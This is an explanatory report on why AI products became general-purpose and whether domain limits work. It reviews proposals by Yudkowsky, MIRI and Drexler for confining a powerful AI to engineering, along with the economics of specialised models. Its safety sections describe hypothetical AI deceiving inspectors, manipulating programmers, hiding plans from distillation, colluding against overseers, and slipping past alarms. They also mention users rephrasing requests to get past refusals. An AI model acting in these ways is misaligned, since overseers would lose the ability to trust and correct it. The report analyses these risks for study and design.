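# Domain-restricted AI and general-purpose assistants: why products became general and whether domain limits still work

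## What it means for an AI system to be narrow or general

Domain restriction means limiting an AI system to one field of work by restricting what it knows, what it will answer or what it is connected to. For most of the history of AI, nobody needed to impose such a limit because each program did only one job. A chess program, for example, could not read an X-ray. Large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, can each do many jobs. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the leading AI companies have mostly sold general-purpose assistants, which run on a language model and take almost any request, from tax questions to computer code.

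Between about 2015 and 2022, several AI safety writers proposed that the first very powerful AI should work on a narrow technical problem and know little about anything else. One version was task-directed AGI, a proposed AI of human level or above that carries out bounded orders and has no open-ended goals of its own. Whether anyone could still build such a system depends partly on what "narrow" means and partly on at which stages of development a limit can be added. An imaginary assistant that helps engineers design bridges can illustrate both points.

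### How a language model becomes a product

Older AI systems were narrow because of how they were built. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Developers start from a task, collect inputs with the correct answers, and train a model to reproduce those answers. A bridge inspectorate might gather thousands of photographs of girders, each labelled "cracked" or "sound". The resulting model sorts photographs of girders and does nothing else. If the inspectors later want to detect rust, they will usually build another model from scratch.

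A language model starts without a task of this kind. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer has the model predict missing or upcoming words in a vast body of text and adjusts its internal numbers (parameters, or weights) to reduce its errors. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. A model that completes the sentence "The usual adult dose of paracetamol is" well has learned a little pharmacology, and it learns some Roman law, baking and structural engineering from other sentences. Wang and colleagues trace the generality of these models to pretraining. To predict words in arbitrary text, a model forms an internal representation of language, and that representation supports many tasks for which nobody trained it.

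Pretraining is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant.

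The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or by rewarding it for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, but it starts with a working model, and a company can do it without knowing how another developer built that model. A bridge-design firm could fine-tune a general model on ten years of the firm's own calculations. Under Wang and colleagues' classification, the result would still be a general-purpose model, because the extra training customises the broad internal representation without replacing it.

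The system prompt comes last. It contains the standing instructions that a product's operator gives the model before the user writes anything. For the bridge assistant, it might be: "You help civil engineers design bridges. Decline all other requests." *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that training changes a model's parameters, while a deployed model can respond differently to instructions and examples with its parameters unchanged. So a system prompt can tell a model not to discuss medicine, but it cannot remove what the model learned about medicine in pretraining.

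The operator also adds ordinary software around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Such a system may include filters that block certain inputs or outputs and tools that let the model take actions.

A developer or operator can place a limit at any of these points. Before pretraining, the developer can leave medical texts out of the training data (data filtering). After pretraining, the developer can try to remove the knowledge, either by unlearning (changing the model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or skill) or by pruning (deleting parts of the network, ideally those that the wanted skill does not need). Fine-tuning can teach the model to decline medical questions. A system prompt can instruct it to do the same, a filter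 can catch whatever gets through, and the operator can withhold tools. These options differ enormously in cost. Only the organisation that pays for pretraining can choose the training data, whereas any customer can write a system prompt in a few minutes, though a system prompt leaves all the knowledge in the model.

### Ability, willingness and connections

People who call an AI system narrow may mean quite different limits, as three builds of the bridge assistant show.

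Suppose first that an assistant for bridge engineering knows nothing of medicine, because its developer pretrained it only on mechanics, materials, building codes and enough everyday language to follow instructions. Its *ability* is narrow. If a user asks for a drug dose, it can at best guess, however the question is phrased. But a model can also take on a new task from examples in the prompt, without retraining, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes as in-context learning. A user could paste in a chapter of a medical textbook and ask questions about it. How well the model would cope presumably depends on how much general reading skill it needed for bridge engineering.

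Now suppose the firm starts from a general model and trains or instructs it to decline medical questions. The assistant knows medicine but refuses to discuss it, so it is narrow in its *willingness*. Willingness here means how training and instructions dispose the model to respond, and doesn't imply that the model feels reluctant. The restriction works only as long as the model keeps refusing. For harmful requests, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attacks have become harder but that users can still sometimes get what they want by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Someone who wanted medical advice from the bridge assistant could try the same methods.

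In a third build, the model may know medicine and be ready to talk about it, but the surrounding software accepts only drawings from it. It has no web access, no email and no control over machinery. This build is narrow in its *connections*. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) calls this property efficacy and treats it separately from generality. It contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions. It grades efficacy from 0 to 5 according to how large an effect a system can have and what kind of environment it acts in. A system with a small range of effects rates 2 if people stand between it and the physical world, and 3 if it acts on physical objects directly. The bridge assistant rates 2 as long as an engineer reads each drawing and decides whether to build from it. If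 the firm sends the drawings straight to a steel-cutting machine, the rating goes up, even though the model is the same.

Connections are therefore the easiest of these limits to inspect and the easiest for an operator to undo. They can also restrict less than they appear to. For example, an engineering drawing has a title block and annotations, and either could hold a paragraph on an unrelated subject such as antibiotics.

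A system can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another. A model whose knowledge is limited to bridges might have authority to order steel and direct cranes, while a model whose knowledge covers nearly every subject might be able to produce only drawings. A buyer or regulator therefore learns little from the statement that a product is "restricted to bridge design."

### Allow-lists and block-lists

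Limits on what a system may know or do also differ in whether they list what is allowed or what is forbidden. An allow-list limit excludes everything not listed, as when an assistant may work only on bridges. A block-list limit permits everything not listed, as when an assistant may help with anything except medicine.

An allow-list or a block-list can apply to ability, willingness or connections. For training data, an allow-list means building a library of engineering texts, and a block-list means removing the medical parts from a general collection. For tools, the firm can use an allow-list to grant access only to the drawing program, or a block-list to grant access to everything on the office network except email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers who filter training data to reduce harmful content and to remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. This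 filtering is a form of block-list, and the resulting model is still general.

The choice between an allow-list and a block-list matters most for requests that nobody anticipated. If a user asks the bridge assistant to write a computer virus, an allow-list excludes the request even though its author never considered viruses, while a block-list that covers only medicine lets it through. But the allow-list also excludes harmless, useful requests that its author forgot to include.

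An allow-list also needs a boundary around its subject, and real subjects rarely have clear ones. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a test of whether assistants keep to their assigned field, sorts questions into those inside the domain, those outside but related, and those unrelated to it. In one example, an assistant for children's nutrition is asked which blood-test result confirms diabetes in adults. The test classes the question as related but out of domain, though a reasonable person might be unsure. The bridge assistant would regularly get such questions. An engineer who designs a footbridge has to know how much sway makes pedestrians feel unwell, which is partly a medical question. A block-list on medicine has the same problem, because it could exclude that question even though the engineer needs the answer to design the bridge.

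### The dispute over the word "narrow"

Narrow AI has no agreed definition, but it is usually defined by its range of competence. The international standard on AI terminology (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines narrow AI as a type of system "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem". It defines general AI as addressing a broad range of tasks with satisfactory performance, and adds in a note that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform every task a human can.

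Definitions of narrow and general AI can lead to different classifications of similar systems, as protein research shows. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a division between narrow and general AI that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, and gives protein structure prediction as an example of narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecule, as general-purpose AI, on the grounds that people can adapt such models to a variety of other tasks, such as designing new molecules.

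Several researchers describe generality in degrees instead of dividing systems into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels. Level 2 is mastery of a family of related tasks, such as board games, and level 5 covers the whole range of human cognitive work. Chollet had earlier graded systems in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle: new examples of a known task, then unforeseen situations within one broad field such as driving, then entirely new tasks across many fields.

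*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, May 2026) makes a more radical proposal. Kriuk argues that the single-domain definition no longer works, because a language model that translates, summarises and writes code has one "domain" only if the word means almost nothing. Kriuk instead calls a system narrow if a human has to supply new behaviour from outside whenever changed circumstances require it. On this definition most foundation models (large pretrained models that serve as the base for many products) are narrow, since people must write new prompts for them, fine-tune them or connect them to new sources of information. If the bridge firm expands from Norway to Japan and an employee has to rewrite the system prompt around Japanese earthquake rules, both the assistant and the general model underneath it are narrow.

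Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, had already observed that a narrow system typically needs human reconfiguration when its context shifts, and classed language models as narrow systems whose scope is broad compared with any individual human mind. In-context learning is the obvious objection, since a model that picks up a new task from a few lines of text seems to adapt by itself. Kriuk replies that somebody still had to choose those lines. But a human employee also needs to be told that the firm has moved into Japan, and few people would call the employee narrow for that. The reply also weakens as AI agents improve, because an agent that noticed the new location and looked up the earthquake rules unprompted would, by Kriuk's test, be less narrow than one that waited for instructions.

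The larger problem with using Kriuk's definition to restrict a system is that it doesn't measure what the system can do. Kriuk says explicitly that capability and narrowness are independent, so a very capable system can be very narrow. A model that can diagnose illnesses, write malware and design bridges may therefore count as narrow, even for someone who wanted an assistant without the first two abilities.

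Others object to the word "general". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even human intelligence is specialised, because evolution shaped it for a small set of tasks. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is in their view good only by human standards, since ordinary computer programs beat him easily. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has objected that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people fail to notice their own blind spots. They may well be right about universal intelligence, but an assistant that handles law, medicine and engineering still covers more than one that handles only engineering.

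From here on, "narrow" has its usual meaning of competent, or permitted to act, in a single field. When the difference matters, this report specifies whether the limit is on what a system can do, what it will do, or what it is connected to. "General" means useful across many unrelated fields, though far from able to do everything. Legislators have written their own definitions of general-purpose models, which are best discussed alongside the laws that use them.

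In the usual sense of the terms, the assistants sold today are plainly general, while the early safety proposals called for plainly narrow systems. Why did the products become general? And can anyone still enforce a domain limit when the underlying model was typically trained on text about nearly everything?

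## The early proposals to confine a powerful AI to engineering

The writers who first proposed narrow systems were worried about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at intellectual work. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had described how such a system might act on goals its makers never intended, and suggested that fully solving this problem could take a long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and K. Eric Drexler did much of the work on what a safer first system might look like in the meantime. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, began with the question of what goals to give a machine. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began with what a machine should know.

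### Task-directed AGI and the minimality principle

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Arbital is an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI safety. Its entry *Task-directed AGI* describes an AGI that takes only bounded orders, which are orders it can finish with a limited amount of effort. "Paint this car pink" is a bounded order, provided that the system stops when the car is pink. A system that valued pink cars in general would always have a reason to paint another one.

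The alternative was what Bostrom called a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own authority. Arbital lists several reasons why a task-directed AGI might be safer. It can ask its user about an ambiguous order if it notices the ambiguity. It needs only enough power for its tasks, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Explaining how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than explaining everything that people value. Still, the entry says that limiting an AGI to tasks might only turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. It also warns that whoever gives the orders will face temptation for as long as the system runs.

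A task-directed AGI with bounded orders could still work in many fields, designing a bridge for one task and an election campaign for the next. The argument for keeping it to one field comes from Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle*, an entry last edited in October 2017. He assumed that once one group had built an AGI, others would follow within about six months, and that one of theirs would destroy the world unless somebody prevented it. The first AGI therefore had to do something drastic enough to prevent this, which he called a pivotal act. Because every increase in power brought more danger, he argued, its developers should choose the least dangerous plan that would work.

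Yudkowsky judged the danger of a plan by the thinking it required of the AI. By this measure, a plan involving toxic chemicals could be safer than one involving only conversation, if the conversation required the AI to work out how to persuade people. He was especially wary of an AI that looks for ways to reach its goal in every domain it knows. Suppose the bridge assistant from the previous section has to make a crossing cheaper. It will try other spans and other grades of steel if it searches only within structural engineering, but if it searches every domain, it may discover that misleading the safety inspector saves more money than either.

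Yudkowsky therefore wanted routine searches to stay inside one domain. He accepted that some tasks would need a wider search, but wanted such searches to be rare and visible to the programmers. The programmers would have to give permission beforehand and check the results before the AI continued. This is an allow-list for where a system looks for answers, and it does not specify how much the system knows.

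### MIRI's 2017 strategy

MIRI (2017) built these ideas into an outline of how humanity might get through the arrival of AGI, published that December as part of a fundraising appeal. In the outline, people need a stable period to think before they decide on the long-term future. Reaching it requires new technology that can end the period in which any careless AGI project could cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology in time was to have task-directed AGI develop it. The project would only have to automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks."

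MIRI called the system for this job "minimal aligned AGI", where "aligned" means that the system does what its developers intend. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, explains that "minimal" refers to the system's abilities, not to its alignment, as some readers had thought. Bensinger wrote that developers should make the system as safe as they can and give it no more ability than the job requires. Each further ability is one more thing to align and one more thing that can fail. He also said that MIRI had no plan to build this AGI itself. The outline described the course of events that would surprise MIRI least if everything turned out well.

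In the comments, a reader asked whether developers could run a system at a small scale if it had a known flaw that would appear only at large scale. The reply was that a project that had to rely on this would already be in a very bad position. A promising system would never start searching for solutions to problems that its developers didn't want solved, whereas a poor one would search and fail. It might fail only because it had too little hardware, and then succeed as soon as it got more.

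Developers can tell these two systems apart only if they know what each one is computing. So MIRI wanted developers to be able to say which problem each part of an AGI was solving, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no unexpected holes. It did not expect most approaches to AGI to allow this, and thought that making the ones that didn't safe afterwards would take years.

### Drexler's design, step by step

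Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumed a worse starting point, in which AI systems can already improve other AI systems very quickly, nobody can understand their internal workings, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. He also assumed that people would use these systems anyway because the profits and scientific benefits would be so large. He was looking for an interim way to get useful work out of them, possibly including work on the control problem itself.

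His central idea is that the ability to learn is separate from having knowledge. An infant knows almost nothing, yet we call it intelligent because it can learn. If engineers could build an AI that learns very well but knows almost nothing, they could decide what to teach it.

The first step is to produce that learner. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest complete specification of something. Drexler describes an operation with three inputs: an AI that does the work, an AI for it to rewrite, and a standard for judging the result. Normally the standard would be better performance:

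Improve(base AI, object AI, smarter) → smarter AI

Drexler substitutes a standard of size, subject to tests of learning ability:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, smallest that passes the tests) → distilled AI

The tests measure what the new AI can do after suitable teaching, so facts that it could learn later only add to its size. A vocabulary is bulky and easy to teach, so it goes. The distilled AI cannot work it out again by pure thought either, because nothing in logic determines whether people speak English, Chinese or Klingon. The same applies to history and most of biology, and even chemistry depends on quantities such as the mass of the electron. Drexler expected roughly the formal sciences to survive, such as mathematics, logic and statistics. (AI developers now mostly use "distillation" for training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Drexler's distilled AI has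 to match only the original's ability to learn.)

Distillation should also remove any plans the original AI had formed, since a specific plan for the outside world consists largely of facts about that world. Drexler considers whether a hostile AI might hide a plan inside parts it needs for learning. He answers that the rewriting process would build new, compact parts with the same function, so nobody would have to understand the old ones to discard them. But in his formula, the suspect AI does the rewriting itself. His better answer is to distil from a version saved before the system became dangerous. This works only if the ability to improve AI systems arrives before dangerous agency does, which Drexler says he is assuming.

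In the second step, engineers control and audit all the information that the learner receives, a practice Drexler calls knowledge metering. They give it general exercises in learning and then the material of a single specialty. They still can't read the finished network, but they know everything that went into it. Drexler suggests theorem provers, computer architects and designers of hypersonic aircraft as possible specialists. The aircraft designer would have to solve structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems together, at a level no human could match, without knowing anything about politics. A second round of distillation could then remove whatever the specialty doesn't need, including the ability to learn anything more.

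However, the tasks themselves carry information. A system that had designed bridges for a thousand towns might infer a good deal about where people live and how they travel. Drexler proposes starting every task from the same saved state, so that the system retains nothing from earlier tasks. This also makes the system easier to debug, because it doesn't change between tasks. A looser version would let the system keep compact results such as theorems or circuit designs.

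Because a narrow specialist can usually solve only part of a problem, Drexler joins several of them through fixed interfaces. Each specialist accepts a task description and returns a result in the format of its field, such as an equation or a physical specification. He compares the arrangement to an engineering team. He acknowledges that the specialists, like members of such a team, can do together what none of them can do alone, so a system built from safe parts could still be risky.

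Drexler uses allow-lists to limit what the system can do and what it is connected to. He does not rely on the system to refuse requests, as someone writing a system prompt must.

In hindsight, separating learning from knowledge looks like the hardest part. Drexler argued that this separation already existed in 2015, because a deep learning program was compact before training and took its content from the data. That remains true of an untrained network. But a language model gets much of its skill at picking up new tasks from pretraining, which also teaches it facts, and it isn't obvious that a developer can produce that skill without also teaching the facts.

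### The engineering system in Drexler's appendix

Drexler's appendix applies the method to engineering design, where he thought people already understood how to divide the work. For example, an engineer who wants a footbridge discusses it with a "chat-and-sketch-bot" that can handle the user's language and preferences and the vocabulary of the field. The bot turns the conversation into annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria. A specification generator turns those into a formal, essentially physical description of the task, covering the span, the loads and the permitted movement. The components that do the engineering work from this description and do not need ordinary language.

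Design generators propose candidate bridges, sometimes starting from a catalogue of earlier solutions. Design evaluators score the candidates against the requirements and can use a simulation server, for example to find out how a deck behaves in high wind. The cycle repeats as often as necessary. A separate component translates the result into a form that the chat-and-sketch-bot can present. It also reports requirements that are ambiguous, contradictory or impossible, so that the engineer can revise them.

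A curator adds a design to the catalogue if it is new and performs well enough. The catalogue gives the system a long-term memory for engineering even if every component starts each task afresh. Drexler wanted the catalogue to hold designs in a compact, adjustable form. A general truss with a variable span takes less information to describe than a truss built for one river, and it is more useful to later projects.

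This arrangement reduces a problem with the drawings-only bridge assistant, which could have included a paragraph about antibiotics in its annotations. Drexler's inner components exchange formal descriptions, which leave much less room for stray text. The chat-and-sketch-bot still has to converse with people, but it does none of the design work. An engineer checking the system for manipulation would know to examine that component first.

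### An AI that thinks only about nanotechnology

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a forerunner of Yudkowsky's narrowest proposal, describes an AI that understands materials and machines extremely well but may model minds only in a few approved ways. The name alludes to the behaviourist psychologists, who avoided discussing what went on inside people's heads. An AI with only a crude model of its programmers would have trouble manipulating them, and one that couldn't think about AI would find it harder to improve itself. Yudkowsky also worried that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person.

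Such an AI could still work on nanotechnology, here meaning machines built with atomic precision. Yudkowsky thought these machines would be powerful enough for a pivotal act. His usual example was a swarm of self-replicating machines that melts every GPU, the chips that run most AI. He said he didn't plan to do this and had a safer act in mind, which he declined to name.

In a written conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested having an early AGI make progress on alignment. Yudkowsky objected that the AGI would then have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered both more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, which he also called "lethally dangerous". He expected any working solution to be about 98% a matter of keeping the AI away from dangerous topics it didn't absolutely need.

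Yudkowsky put the proposal to Drexler in late 2022, in an online exchange included in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*. Drexler had argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) for thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, and he now wanted diverse AI systems to propose, criticise and audit one another's answers. Yudkowsky expected systems much smarter than people to cooperate with each other against their overseers. He asked how systems too weak to do that would stop somebody else's stronger AI six months later. Drexler answered that they could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks on defences, within fixed limits of time and resources. He said people could use this work to build physical defences before any hostile AI existed.

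Yudkowsky preferred a single AGI that would think only about nanotechnology and one application of it, and not about AGI design, its programmers or any other minds. The developers would give it no initial knowledge of the excluded subjects and would add an alarm to detect whether it reasoned its way to them. The alarm would be imperfect because people can see only part of what such a system is doing. If it went off, the developers should shut down the whole line of research, because their basic safety assumptions would have failed. If they only stopped that train of thought and carried on, a later one, perhaps the twentieth, would get past the alarm.

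He expected even this to fail and called it the best attempt at a doomed design. He still thought it much safer than having AIs watch each other, because an AI that looks for deception in other AIs has to be good at thinking about minds and deception. For the same reason, he could hardly have accepted Drexler's suggestion of handing strategic planning to AI systems.

### Objections from the time

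Arbital's *Limited AGI* argues that an AGI has no separate modules for thinking about cars and thinking about planes, so a developer can't simply make one strong and the other weak. Both abilities may come from the same general machinery. Yudkowsky made the same point in his conversation with Ngo, noting that people can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". He also argued that no one could train a system to drive red cars very well and leave it unable to drive blue ones. At most, he thought, the developer might get it to refuse to drive the blue ones.

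The argument also counts against his own proposal. An AI that can invent nanotechnology presumably has most of what it needs to reason about people, even if it has never done so. The developers would then be relying on it not to start, which explains why Yudkowsky wanted an alarm.

Ngo thought that abilities might be easier to separate than this. Human brains evolved to survive and compete, with very little selection for doing science, so a machine trained only on science might lack much of what makes people seek power. In his example, an AI trained on experiments that last hours or days might become excellent at interpreting results but still lose track of what it was doing after a week, because its training never required a long memory. Ngo added that people will tend to treat different human abilities as a single thing as long as nobody knows how they work.

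Yudkowsky agreed that some narrow systems might be easier to contain. A system that only produced machine-checkable proofs might be far easier, and he said he would switch to that research at once if a proof could save the world. He thought an AI that did science would be harder to contain because it would have to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to choose between them. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider that other people had built and run would fall in between. But he could not think of a pivotal act that such limited systems could perform.

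Yudkowsky and Ngo also both drew on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky pointed out that it had generalised across subjects with a simpler architecture than even he had thought necessary. Ngo replied that it could do a range of reasoning tasks with little sign of pursuing goals. GPT-3 was evidence against confining a system's knowledge by subject, and weaker evidence that broad knowledge need not bring dangerous goals.

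Another objection to Drexler's method is that an AI may infer what nobody has taught it. Drexler thought engineers could sometimes set firm bounds on inference, as with vocabulary. But he wrote that for samples of informal knowledge about the world, the extent of what an AI could infer might be "extraordinarily hard to judge." A more hopeful commenter on the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky suggested hiding enough about human biology and the physical world that a narrow AI could give useful answers but couldn't model the world well enough to take it over. However, a useful engineering AI needs a good deal of physics, and nobody could say in advance how much else it could infer from that. Researchers have since tested whether models can reconstruct withheld facts.

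Drexler's appendix ends by conceding that circuit design and strategic planning, viewed abstractly, lie on one continuum. A system designing a circuit starts from a desired result and looks for steps that lead to it, and a strategist does the same with armies or negotiations. Drexler also acknowledged that a system could follow his template exactly and still be unacceptably risky. He had no criterion for where on the continuum the danger starts, and he offered his techniques as a way to expand the range of what people could recognise as safe.

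Readers of Yudkowsky's reply to Drexler questioned whether nanotechnology was a suitable subject. One doubted that anyone knew it was possible, and added that the technologies needed for a pivotal act might be impossible to design without thinking about minds. On the first point, another replied that living cells and known physics give good grounds for believing in molecular machines. A third thought Yudkowsky had skipped the intermediate steps, because the published experiments were too patchy for even a superintelligence to work out the details without much new laboratory work. This matters for confinement because an AI that has to direct laboratory work is likely to deal with the people who do it.

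The second doubt is harder to answer. Even the footbridge's design depends on how crowds walk and what users find alarming. Arbital acknowledges that the AI would need a reliable way to tell whenever it was modelling a human, "including modeling something else that was partially affected by humans". That covers most of what engineers work with. The entry also considers having people approve each new subject before the AI thinks about it, but notes that they couldn't keep up if a new human-related subject came up every second.

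### The developer both authors had in mind

MIRI said that a project to build a minimal AGI would need strong security, secrecy about its research, trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, and enough of a lead over its rivals to spend a long time on safety. MIRI later added that the technical leaders must be free to delete the code or abandon the project without interference. It believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

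Yudkowsky also expected events to move too fast for a consumer market to matter. In the 2021 conversation, he guessed that less than five years would separate roughly human-level AGI from AGI that could destroy the world. He said he wouldn't be surprised if the world ended before companies sold self-driving cars to the mass market. Ngo expected people to use the first such systems to create great wealth and advance science. Yudkowsky regarded profitable uses as more dangerous than theorem proving, but he did not discuss what would happen if customers had several years to choose between a narrow system and a general one.

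Drexler took commercial pressure more seriously. He expected people to exploit superintelligence widely, and he listed the cost and delay of safeguards among the questions that needed study. He hoped developers would accept his method because it resembled good research practice. But he too relied on the developer to reduce a powerful general system to almost nothing before using it, and then to train it in one field at a time. He had specialist tools in mind, such as a chat-and-sketch-bot that could use the language of one branch of engineering.

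Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that developers would make such sacrifices. Commenting on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, he argued that an AI that asks people to make every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical, especially once people needed AI advice to make those decisions. He preferred an AI that predicts what its user would say and asks only occasionally. Yudkowsky thought predicting human wishes that well was much harder than getting a cautious system to make a burrito with few side effects.

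Christiano was blunter about an AI barred from modeling minds. In a comment on *Behaviorist genie*, he wrote that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, it must have a deep fault that would cause trouble one way or another. He also thought it "would be shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, unless the world became very well coordinated first.

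## Economic and theoretical arguments for general and for specialised systems

The disadvantages of a narrow system for its users are partly financial, and simple arithmetic helps in assessing those. They also depend on how AI systems learn, which researchers argued about for years before they had good measurements.

### The cost of one model or many

Suppose a company wants AI for many domains, such as bridge design, tax and contract law. It can train one general model for all of them or a specialist for each. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, list three main costs: a large fixed cost of training, an additional cost for each fine-tuned version, and a low cost each time somebody uses the model. Leaving fine-tuning aside for now, let *n* be the number of domains and *q* the amount of use in each. The general model costs *F* to train and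 *c* per unit of use to serve. Each specialist costs *f* to train and *s* per unit to serve. One general model is cheaper when

F + nqc < n(f + qs)

The company pays *F* only once and *f* for every domain. But a specialist can usually be smaller than a general model, so each use takes less computing power.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. The general model costs 1,000 to train and 2 per unit to serve, while each specialist costs 30 to train and 0.5 per unit to serve.

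| Domains | Units of use per domain | Total cost of one general model | Total cost of specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| 67 | 10 | 2,340 | 2,345 |
| 100 | 10 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| 50 | 20 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 41,000 | 40,000 |

For each domain, the general model saves the company 30 in training but costs an extra 1.5 to serve per unit of use. At 10 units per domain, the net saving is 15, so the general model is cheaper from 67 domains up, where the savings cover the initial 1,000. At 20 units, the extra serving cost is also 30, so the general model is never cheaper, however many domains the company adds.

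Real demand is probably uneven. Suppose 5 domains have 200 units of use each and another 95 have 5 each. One general model would cost 3,950 in total, and a hundred specialists would cost about 3,738. Training specialists for the 5 busy domains and a general model for the rest would cost only 2,600.

*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) compares the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o and a fine-tuned local model to pick out findings from radiology reports. GPT-4o cost $0.0024 per report at the standard price, while the fine-tuned model cost about $0.00016 on a local chip, plus about $6 to set up. Over three years, the local model would recover its setup cost at roughly 900 reports a year. The $6 covers only computing, and adding $1,000 of staff time would raise the break-even point to about 150,000 reports a year. It also excludes the cost of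 pretraining the model, which somebody else had already paid.

The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that serving models now takes more energy than training them, partly because reasoning models do much more computation per query.

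However, developers can also make general models cheaper to serve. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing component sends each piece of text to only a few of many small sub-networks, so the rest need no computation for it. If this halved the general model's serving cost in the example, from 2 to 1, the general model would be cheaper overall for 51 or more domains, even at 20 units of use.

### Quality, unplanned tasks and economies of scope

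The inequality assumes that a general model and a specialist do equally good work. An engineer would pay a few cents more for a bridge calculation with fewer mistakes, so a modest difference in quality could outweigh the difference in cost. Theory alone doesn't settle which model would do better work. Broad training might teach skills that help in every domain, or it might leave less of the network's capacity for each one. Experiments have since measured some of these effects.

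The inequality also assumes that the company knows its domains in advance. If a customer brings a single unit of work in a new domain, the general model in the example does it for 2, while a new specialist costs 30.5 and the customer has to wait for data collection and training. The general model may do the job badly, but a mediocre answer now is often worth more than a good one next month. Some requests also cross domains, as when the footbridge designer asks how much sway makes pedestrians feel unwell, and with a hundred specialists, somebody has to decide which one gets the question.

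Economies of scope exist when one firm can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms could. Vipra and Korinek expected these to be very large for general models, because the same model can plan a holiday and check computer code with only minor changes. They added that customers spend less time searching if they can get everything in one place. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that a single producer could supply it most cheaply. But they noted that customers often own the data needed for specialised work. A hospital, for example, already has its treatment records, whereas OpenAI would have to buy similar ones.

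Shared training costs are a reason to build a general *model*, while convenience and unplanned tasks are reasons to sell a general *product*. *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (2024) separates generic training, which a developer can do before it has any data from a domain, from the specialisation training that follows. Several domains can share the generic part, and the model's owner could still sell it as many narrow products. A company that cares only about cost might well sell a bridge assistant, but it would probably make one by fine-tuning or instructing a general model. The assistant would then do only a narrow range of tasks, though it would be capable of many more, which is the reverse of what Drexler wanted in 2015.

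### The Bitter Lesson

The cost comparison assumes fixed models, but some ways of building AI improve faster than others. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation had far outperformed methods that rely on human expertise.

Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper. The amount available hardly changes during a single research project, so a researcher who wants better results soon will build in what experts know. This works for a while, but over a longer period far more computing power becomes available, and the built-in knowledge makes that power harder to use. Sutton names two kinds of method that can use it: search, such as looking through huge numbers of possible chess moves, and learning.

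Chess is his first example. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened about 20 years later in Go, where programs also learned by playing themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

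Sutton's argument is for general methods, which can also produce specialised systems, such as the program that beat Kasparov, which could only play chess. His argument supports building a general assistant only if the best way to use more computation is to learn from many subjects at once. That assumption is plausible for language, because the amount of text about a subject such as bridges is limited, and a model that has learned from all of it can keep learning only from text about other subjects. It is less plausible for chess, where a program can generate as many new games as it likes by playing itself. Bridge design probably falls in between, since a simulator can test any number of designs but can't interpret a subjective requirement, such as a town council's request for an "elegant" bridge.

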